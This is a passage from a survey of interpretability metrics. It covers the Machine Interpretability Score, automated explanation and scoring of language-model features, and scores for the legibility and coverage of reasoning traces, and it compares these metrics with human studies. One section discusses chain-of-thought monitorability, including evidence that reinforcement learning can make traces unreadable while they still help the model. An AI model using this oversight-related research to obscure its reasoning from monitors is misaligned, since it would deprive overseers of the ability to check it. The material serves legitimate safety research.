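*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier automatic measure, which averages the similarity between pairs of the five images that activate a unit most. If all five look alike, the unit probably responds to one thing. To check the similarity measure, Klindt and colleagues had a program do the participants' task by picking the new image that was more similar to one of the nine strong images. The program's agreement with people's choices reached 0.71 in the early layers of the ResNet-50 network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers.

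This supports their index only indirectly, because the human data tested the program's choices. Klindt and colleagues instead used the five-image average for their analyses, partly because the program often got every choice right and so could not separate good units from very good ones.

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, keeps the participants' task and turns the program's choice into a probability. The calculation has four steps:

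1. A network called DreamSim rates how similar each new image is to each of the 18 example images.
2. For a new image q, the program averages its similarity to the nine strong examples, s(q, E⁺), and to the nine weak ones, s(q, E⁻). The difference is Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. The program compares the difference for the strongly activating new image, q⁺, with the difference for the weakly activating one, q⁻. The probability of the right choice is p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α controls how confident the program is.
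4. The MIS is the average of p over 20 such tasks with different images:

MIS = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀) / 20

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.40 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The difference is 0.20 for q⁺ and −0.10 for q⁻, a gap of 0.30. With α = 6.25, p = σ(6.25 × 0.30) = σ(1.875) ≈ 0.87.

The paper gives α as 0.16, but it probably divides Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) by this number, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference is at most 4. Multiplying it by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.66, yet the reported scores reach 0.99.

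The score depends on people's judgments in two ways. DreamSim was trained partly on people's ratings of which images look alike, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set α using 5 percent of the units with human scores. Since α is the only number they fitted to the unit data, the score is unlikely to be overfitted to those data.

### Agreement with the human scores

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared the MIS with the human scores from the 2023 experiment, both for single units and for averages over each network's tested units. They also tried two older similarity measures in place of DreamSim.

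| Similarity measure | Correlation for network averages | Correlation for single units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |

The correlation for network averages is nearly perfect with all three measures, even though LPIPS is much worse at predicting scores for single units, because averaging cancels out many of the errors. The comparison also covers 14 conditions instead of nine, since two networks were tested in several settings. The extra conditions were presumably the harder versions of the task, where people did much worse, and a wide spread of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

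The correlation of 0.80 for single units is more convincing. Each human score comes from only about 30 responses, so for a unit that people get right 80 percent of the time, the standard error is 7 percentage points. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that this noise alone would limit the correlation to 0.82. The MIS is so close to this limit that showing an improvement would probably require more human data.

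### Testing the score on new units

These correlations use existing human data. For a stronger test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the MIS to predict results before collecting them. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they scored all units that people had not yet judged and selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the low group averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other.

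They then recruited 236 participants to do the image-choice task with these units. People did best on the high group and worst on the low group, with the randomly chosen units from the 2023 experiment in between. Both differences were statistically significant, and the human scores were close to the predicted ones. Across the new units, the MIS correlated with the human scores at 0.85.

Few proxies for attention have passed a test like this, in which the score was computed before new participants were tested. But the correlation of 0.85 is partly due to selecting two groups of units from opposite ends of the scale, which can produce a high correlation even if the score can't order the units within each group. The 0.80 for randomly chosen units is a better guide to how well the MIS distinguishes ordinary units.

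Both networks in the follow-up are convolutional. The human evidence for transformers consists of the 2023 data on the feedforward units of ViT-B and Clip ViT-B.

### Seventy million units

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used an automatic score to measure the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network took less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. They estimate that the same measurements with people would cost more than a billion dollars. This is consistent with the 2023 experiment, which cost at least 12,000 dollars for 767 units, or about 16 dollars per unit.

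A random sample of units would be enough to compare averages, as with CLEVR's questions. Testing 84 units per network, as the 2023 experiment generally did, would still cost about $1.1 million for all 835 networks.

The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet again scoring highest. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The 2023 experiment had found no such relationship when participants saw natural images, but it tested only nine networks and could easily have missed one. In the networks whose units varied most, one cluster of units scored only slightly above 0.5, close to guessing. These units account for much of the difference between networks.

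Researchers can also use the MIS to track a network's interpretability during training, which would be impractical with people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through the images and scored it after each one. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize.

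A unit can be interpretable before the network has learned anything. The average score was already above chance before training, because many units responded to color.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope that researchers will eventually train networks to score well on the MIS, which would require a version of it that works with gradient-based training. They warn that such networks might score well but still be hard for people to understand. The human follow-up doesn't rule this out, because it tested units from networks that had not been trained to raise their MIS.

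### Explaining the features of language models

In language models, researchers usually describe units in words. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) established the procedure for writing and scoring these descriptions. GPT-4 reads excerpts in which a neuron is strongly active and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A language model then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of other excerpts. The score is how closely the predicted activations match the real ones.

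Suppose a neuron's activations for the words in "the bank raised its fees" are 0, 6, 1, 0 and 8. A model given the explanation "words about money" predicts 0, 8, 0, 0 and 7, which correlates with the real values at 0.96. Given "verbs" instead, it predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation is −0.30. OpenAI, which developed this method, published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

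Neurons are often hard to explain because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. The autoencoder calculates the feature activations h from the vector x, reconstructs the vector as x̂, and minimizes

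‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, so most of them stay at zero for any given input.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that an autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to read through. Predicting an activation for every token also takes a lot of compute, so later scores use simpler questions. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature.

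*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses such a score to compare three transformers. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then classified 20 new excerpts per neuron by whether they activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 56.5 percent of the time for an ordinary small transformer and 86.6 percent for a much wider one that allows only some of its neurons to be active at a time. Its accuracy was 66.7 percent for a transformer of the same width without that restriction, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

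The choice of excerpts affects the scores, as it does with images. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when the test used only random excerpts instead of a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives.

### Scoring features without an explanation

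A low score can mean that a feature is hard to understand or that the language model explained it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore removes the explanation from the scoring. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

In the main test, intruder detection, the reader sees five short excerpts. Four activate the feature, and the tokens responsible are highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it and has random tokens highlighted. The reader has to find the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. A feature can score high even if it responds to a pattern that people recognize but can't easily put into words.

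Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time for excerpts with the strongest activations. They then compared their accuracy on each feature with several automatic scores.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
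| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Text similarity | 0.48 |

The first score has an advantage because the language model did the same task as the people. Even so, the correlation of 0.50 for detection is a reason for caution about results like those of *Sparse Transformer*. With only 56 features, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.67, so the relationship could be fairly strong or quite weak. *Sparse Transformer* uses a score of this type and cites earlier research in which such scores agreed closely with human judgments.

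The choice of language model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, found only 27 percent of the intruders, and its results correlated with the human results at 0.64. Claude usually rated features as less interpretable than Paulo and Belrose did. They consider this good news because it suggests language models aren't relying on complicated patterns that people can't see.

The human comparison is much smaller than the one behind the MIS. The raters were the researchers who designed the test, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for most features. For a feature rated on 15 sets with 65 percent accuracy, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points. In a further check on 40 features, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.87. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well people outside the project would do.

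The text-similarity score resembles the MIS. A small network converts each excerpt into a vector, and the score measures whether the excerpts that activate a feature are closer to one another than to the rest. The score did poorly, even though the same approach works well for images. Paulo and Belrose think this is because a feature often depends on one token, while the network compares whole excerpts.

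*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used image captions to adapt the explanation-based scores to features of vision models, and a user study confirmed that the adapted score reflects how good people find the explanations. Standard metrics for sparse autoencoders correlated neither with this score nor with each other, so a researcher could reach different conclusions about the same autoencoder depending on the metric.

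### Similar scores for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores show that a model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights, which can't produce sensible text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained 100 features from each autoencoder and then took the fuzzing test.

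The trained and random models often scored similarly, and for the largest Pythia model the results overlapped. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the test separated them from the trained versions to some extent.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. Its scores were close to chance. The high scores of the random models therefore seem to depend on a word having the same starting vector each time, which requires no training.

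The features support this explanation. One feature of an untrained model was active on the word "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, students' papers and a driver's papers. Such a feature is easy to describe, and its activity is easy to predict, but it only indicates which word is in the text.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i, the entropy in bits is −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase in this way. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations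 well.

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one, automatic scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. The other used autoencoders and found considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because individual words already carry meaning and most occur rarely, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

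Heap and colleagues' result doesn't invalidate the scores as measures of readability. A person would also find the "papers" feature easy to understand, and intruder detection would probably give it a high score because the same word would be highlighted in all four activating excerpts. But a high average isn't evidence that the features reveal what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend always scoring a random version of the model for comparison, and they don't claim that features from trained models are meaningless.

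### From a readable unit to a model's decision

The human follow-up to the MIS showed that the score can predict whether people will recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly. This helps a researcher choose a few hundred units to study out of millions. Participants never saw how the network classified an image, though, so the experiment didn't test whether they could predict or explain the classification.

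A unit affects a decision only through its connections to the rest of the network. Suppose a network's score for "cow" is the sum of its units' activations, each multiplied by a connection weight. One unit responds to grass, which any participant would recognize. Its activation is 5 and its weight is 0.1, so it adds 0.5 to the score. Another unit responds to horns, car mirrors and some kinds of lettering. Its activation is 2 and its weight is 3, so it adds 6. The MIS would be higher for the first unit, even though the second adds 12 times as much to the "cow" score.

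To find out how much a unit affects the output, a researcher has to change its activation and observe the result, as in the deletion tests for attention. Some newer scores for language models measure how well an explanation predicts the effect of such a change.

A set of readable units can also leave out much of what the model does. If explanations captured a layer's features completely, a researcher could replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and the model would work almost as well. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier research and describe the results as mostly negative.

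## Scoring the readability of written reasoning

MAC's reasoning steps were attention maps, but today's reasoning models write out their steps as a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call this text a trace, and each step is usually a sentence or a paragraph. Because a trace is written in words, a proxy can grade the text itself to estimate how well a person could follow it.

### Legibility and coverage

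In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to grade reasoning traces. They want developers to notice if a model's reasoning stops being readable, because people could then no longer check it for signs of bad intent. The grader gives each trace two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well a typical person can follow the trace without help, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the trace.

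| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | All the reasoning needed |
| 3 | A few unclear phrases | Most of the steps |
| 2 | Some parts make no sense | Several important steps missing |
| 1 | Only small pieces make sense | Just a few relevant ideas |
| 0 | Gibberish, or not in the user's language | None of the steps |

The rater's instructions include examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and in each the model correctly answers that the hypotenuse is 5.

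| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and calculates √(9 + 16) = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the calculation without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the complete reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the complete reasoning, then rejects it and arrives at 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

A person who read the last trace would wrongly expect the model to answer 2.92. The trace still gets full marks because Emmons and colleagues score whether the reasoning the model needed is visible somewhere in the text, not whether the text agrees with the answer. Traces can therefore get perfect scores even when simulatability is poor.

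The rater grades only traces that led to a right answer on a difficult task. On an easy task, the model might not need its written reasoning, and after a wrong answer, a muddled trace may only show that the task was too hard for the model. The rater does not lower a trace's score for length or dead ends alone.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) defines readability differently. It uses a language model to judge which of two traces a person could follow more easily, and one of the three criteria in the prompt is that the trace contains no false claims. A clearly written mistake would count against a trace there but not in the scoring by Emmons and colleagues, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

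### Scores for five models

Emmons and colleagues rated five models on four sets of difficult questions: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, ARC AGI and AIME. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main rater and repeated the ratings with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility, Pro as rater | Legibility, Flash as rater | Coverage, Pro as rater | Coverage, Flash as rater |
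|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between models mostly negligible and the two raters' results similar. But one point on the five-step scale equals 25 percentage points, so small differences in average scores can hide many imperfect traces. If each imperfect Qwen3 trace lost only one point for legibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked down about 11 percent of Qwen3's traces and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 26 percent.

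The second rater was meant to show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favors its own writing. Both raters are Gemini models, so the comparison can't rule out a preference they share.

Emmons and colleagues used damaged text to check that the rater works. They first took one good trace about a chemistry problem and made worse versions by hand, with flowery nonsense or missing steps. They adjusted the rater's instructions until the scores matched the ones they expected, so this agreement is not an independent test. They then damaged many more traces automatically. Legibility fell to between 0 and 50 percent when they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, and coverage fell when they removed paragraphs or an important step.

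These tests show that the rater can tell a readable trace from a ruined one. But all the traces in the table score at the top of the scale, where the tests give little evidence of whether a person would notice the difference between a 3 and a 4. Nobody compared the scores with human readers' scores, apart from a human judgment of the original chemistry trace.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses the same instructions with a third rater, GPT-OSS 20B. It reports that training a model only for correct answers lowered legibility by 2.1 points, while training it for faithfulness raised legibility by 1.5 points. Both changes are differences between two sets of machine ratings, and both are smaller than the 3.7 points by which the two Gemini raters disagreed about Qwen3.

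### Raters that know more than the reader

Coverage depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a trace claims that a mathematical group must be cyclic because it has 15 elements. The claim is true, and a rater that has learned the theorem behind it may see no gap, but a student who hasn't learned it can't follow the step. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's abilities determine which steps a trace can leave out and still get a perfect score.

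The legibility instructions tell the rater to imagine a typical person, but the tests with damaged text don't show that it can disregard its own knowledge when a passage is merely difficult. If it can't, it will overstate how readable a trace is for anyone less capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are consistent with this, although the two raters may simply differ in strictness.

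Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore use weaker readers and test them instead of asking for their opinion. A small language model sees the beginning of a trace and has to finish the task. The score is the small model's average accuracy over beginnings of different lengths:

score = (1/n) Σₓ a(x)

where a(x) is its accuracy after reading the first x percent of the steps and n is the number of lengths. If accuracy is 20, 40, 70 and 90 percent after each quarter of the trace, the score is 55 percent.

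The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 models on questions about mathematics, science and logic. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its traces' usefulness to the small readers was −0.39. GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate model but came eleventh in usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, came third in accuracy and first in usefulness. The rank correlation calculated from the 12 models' published ranks is only about −0.17, so the results are weak evidence that more accurate models write less useful traces.

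The result for length is also mixed. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest traces, at 686 tokens on average, and ranked seventh in usefulness. OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest, at 5,716 tokens, and ranked second. A short trace can leave out the steps that a weaker reader needs.

Long traces burden human readers in a way that they don't burden language models. At about three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need 18 minutes to read an average OpenReasoning trace and two minutes to read an average Gemma trace. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in traces described them as too long, repetitive and poorly structured. They also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the reasoning corrected itself or branched. A readability score that ignores length and dead ends leaves out much of what made the task hard for them.

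Weak readers can err in the opposite direction, because a small model may fail at algebra that a person finds easy. The two main readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, ranked the 12 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of small model, but Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers. They also found that scores from open reward models, which are trained to grade other models' outputs, did not track how useful the reasoning was to the small readers.

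### Ratings by people

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what people think of traces with how useful the traces are for training. The questions concern events that overlap in time, and a short list of facts contains the answer. Bhambri and colleagues used four kinds of text:

- DeepSeek-R1's original traces
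- summaries of these traces, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 100 words
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and the answer
- correct traces that an algorithm produced by picking out the relevant facts.

They trained four small language models on each kind. DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four. The algorithm's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

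They then recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. (The paper's introduction mentions 125 people in five groups, but those figures don't appear in its description of the study.) Each group saw one kind of text for the same five questions and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. The last column shows how mentally demanding participants found the task.

| Text | "I could follow each step" | No major gaps | Mental demand |
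|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Algorithm's traces | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

The paper reports these figures as medians, but 25 whole-number answers can't have a median of 4.65, so they are presumably averages. The differences in ratings between DeepSeek-R1's traces and the algorithm's were statistically significant.

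The text people liked best was therefore the least useful for training, and the text they liked least was usually the most useful. This suggests that a proxy that scores explanations by how much a student model learns from them may favor text that people dislike. The evidence applies only partly to such proxies, because these students learned to give right answers rather than to predict another model's outputs.

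The ratings measure how plausible participants found the text, not how well they understood it. The algorithm's traces got the highest rating, 4.86, for helping participants understand why the model had reached its conclusion, even though no model had written them. Length may also explain part of the preference, since the study had no long text that was clearly written. Nobody asked the participants to predict anything, so the study can't show whether those who felt they had followed each step really had.

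### A readable trace with misleading dependencies

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did set people a task with right and wrong answers. Participants saw the beginning of a trace and had to say which of four earlier sentences had influenced the latest one. To find the right answer, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence at a time and let the model write the latest sentence again. If q is the question, M is the model and the sentences are s₁, s₂ and so on, then sentence c influences sentence t when

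M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where ≉ means that the two new sentences differ in meaning. A language model judged this, and Levy and colleagues kept only clear cases. They confirmed its judgments on a sample of 200 sentences.

One question is about a man who buys 16 glasses. A glass costs 5 dollars, but every second one costs 60 percent of that. DeepSeek-R1's trace goes roughly as follows, with the four options marked A to D:

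1. "Okay, let's see." (A)
2. Each glass normally costs 5 dollars, and every second one costs 60 percent of the price. (B)
3. So every other glass is cheaper. (C)
4. 60 percent of 5 dollars is 3 dollars. (D)
5. So every second glass costs 3 dollars instead of 5.
6. A pair costs 8 dollars, and 8 pairs cost 64 dollars.
7. "Wait, is that right?"

The trace is easy to follow and contains every step of the calculation, so a rater would very likely give it full marks. The participants had to find the sentence that influenced the last one. Most chose D, which is sensible, because a doubt about the result seems to refer to the arithmetic. But the model still wrote the doubt without D, and it wrote a sentence beginning "Therefore, the total cost should be" instead when "Okay, let's see" was missing.

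Across 50 questions of this kind, the 80 participants were right 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant reached 48 percent. Neither a background in science nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40 percent of the time (the abstract gives 42 percent).

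The test is harsher than it looks, for two reasons. Step 5 repeats the result of D, so the model could have used the 3 dollars and still written the same sentence without D. The model also always wrote its most probable continuation, so if "Wait" was only slightly more probable than "Therefore", a trivial change to the text could have reversed their order. "Okay, let's see" may therefore have made "Wait" the more probable word without being the reason for the doubt.

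All participants answered the same 50 questions, about 25 per model, so the result also depends on which questions were chosen. Participants were right 37.8 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent for Qwen3-32B, and a few unusual questions could account for part of this difference.

Even so, the study shows that people who can read every sentence of a model's reasoning may not know how the model used it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated DeepSeek-R1's traces 99.2 percent legible on harder questions. This doesn't contradict the 37.8 percent figure, because Emmons and colleagues explicitly distinguish legibility from faithfulness. The legibility score therefore can't be used as a measure of faithfulness.

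Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid the problem of small reversals. They let the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point in a trace and count how often it reaches the same final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

importance = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

In one geometry trace, the model checks for a mistake twice. The first time, it checks the problem setup, and the probability doesn't change. The second time, it checks the coordinates of one point and finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52 to 94 percent. With 50 attempts, the margin of error at 52 percent is about 14 points, so chance can't explain the rise.

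The two sentences look equally important on the page. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for the task helped considerably on traces with wrong answers but much less on traces with right answers, the only kind that Emmons and colleagues rate. Fluent text therefore doesn't give either kind of reader enough information to tell reliably which steps mattered.

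### Whether traces are becoming harder to read

Researchers usually suspect that reinforcement learning makes reasoning traces hard to read, because it rewards a model for a correct final answer regardless of how the trace is worded. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several reports of this effect. DeepSeek's developers described "poor readability and language mixing" in R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. A penalty for mixing languages made the traces more readable but lowered performance. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in GPT-5's reasoning about code. Jose (2025) reports that some reasoning models perform considerably worse when their illegible passages are removed, so text that people can't understand can still be useful to the model.

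These examples show that unreadable reasoning occurs, but not how often. Sullivan and Koller tested what causes it, using three small models on school mathematics. They trained each model either with reinforcement learning or on written solutions, with five random seeds per method. Three other small models then read part of each trace, without the question, and guessed the answer given by the model that wrote it.

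For Llama and Gemma, traces were harder to use after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so reinforcement learning mainly taught it to stop after giving the answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. This is plausible but not well tested, since the study covers only three models. The comparison also favors training on written solutions, which directly teaches a model to write as those solutions do, and it doesn't show how readable the traces were before training.

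Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's departure from human language limits the reward it can achieve. However, their definition of language covers the answer as well as the trace, so a model that keeps its trace unchanged but becomes more certain of the right answer also counts as departing from human language. The proof therefore doesn't show that a high-scoring model must write traces that people find hard to read.

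None of these studies uses the same rater to score successive versions of a deployed model, which would be needed to establish a trend. The scores that Emmons and colleagues published in 2025 could serve as a starting point, but most outsiders can't score later versions of the leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning traces, and a summary can be easy to read even when the original isn't.

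## Do the scores predict how people perform?

Few researchers have calculated a score and tested people on the same explanations. In one such test, on single units, the Machine Interpretability Score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results. For heatmaps and other explanations of individual outputs, most comparisons have found weak correlations or none. These comparisons mainly used image classifiers and tabular data, so they apply only indirectly to attention maps.

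### Bounding-box scores

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested three common scores for image classifier heatmaps. Each score compares the heatmap with a bounding box that a person drew around the object.

- The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of the heatmap is inside the box. A method's score is the share of images for which it is.
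- Intersection over union (IoU) keeps the part of the heatmap above a certain brightness. It divides the area that this region shares with the box by the area that the two cover together.
- Weakly supervised localization draws a rectangle around the region and counts a hit if the rectangle and the box have an IoU above 0.5.

Suppose the box covers 30 squares of a grid, and the heatmap's region is a rectangle of 24 squares, 20 of which are inside the box. Together they cover 34 squares, so IoU is 20/34, or 0.59, which is a hit under localization. If the brightest square is one of the four outside the box, the same heatmap is a miss in the pointing game.

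Like GQA's grounding score, these scores are based on the assumption that a good heatmap highlights the object. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow and gets a bad score.

### Judging whether a classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen recruited 320 laypeople. About half judged images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of everyday objects and animals, and the others judged images from Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. Participants saw an image with the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw one of four explanations:

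- a GradCAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most increase the classifier's confidence in its label
- a heatmap from a separate network that highlights the most noticeable object and has no access to the classifier
- three similar training images that have the predicted label.

A third of the images had the right label and a third had a wrong one. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The table shows the participants' average accuracy in percent.

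| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the heatmap made without the classifier did about as well as the two attribution maps, with no statistically significant differences among the three. Similar images helped more than GradCAM did. On Stanford Dogs, people were significantly less accurate with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation.

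The averages also depend on how willing people were to reject a label. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would be right about 67 percent of the time, more often than any of the dog groups. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often they occur in ImageNet, people with heatmaps did better than people who saw only the confidence score (up to 88.8 percent compared with 84.8). But again, this included people who saw the heatmap made without the classifier.

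A follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers gave a similar result. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the five who saw GradCAM.

To test the bounding-box scores, Nguyen and colleagues calculated them for each image's heatmap and compared them with people's accuracy on that image.

| Heatmaps | IoU | Pointing game | Localization |
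|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| GradCAM, Stanford Dogs; Extremal Perturbation, both datasets | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's accuracy. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could find the object themselves.

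However, this comparison covers only half of the participants' task. The boxes mark the object that the true label names, so Nguyen and colleagues used only the 150 unaltered images in each dataset that the classifier had labeled correctly. The right answer for these images was always "yes", so the correlations show whether a well-placed heatmap makes people more likely to accept a right label, but not whether it helps them notice a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. For example, if the classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, a heatmap that covers the bird fits either label.

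### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested simulatability, which is closer to understanding a model. In experiments with 1,150 participants, people studied images with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its outputs for new images without heatmaps. The Utility score is based on the ratio

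accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without explanations

so a score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

Each of the three classifiers chose between two classes. The first told huskies from wolves by the background. The second classified leaves, which is hard for laypeople. The third classified ImageNet images and got half of them wrong. A control group saw heatmaps that highlighted visually striking areas and did not depend on the classifier.

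| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

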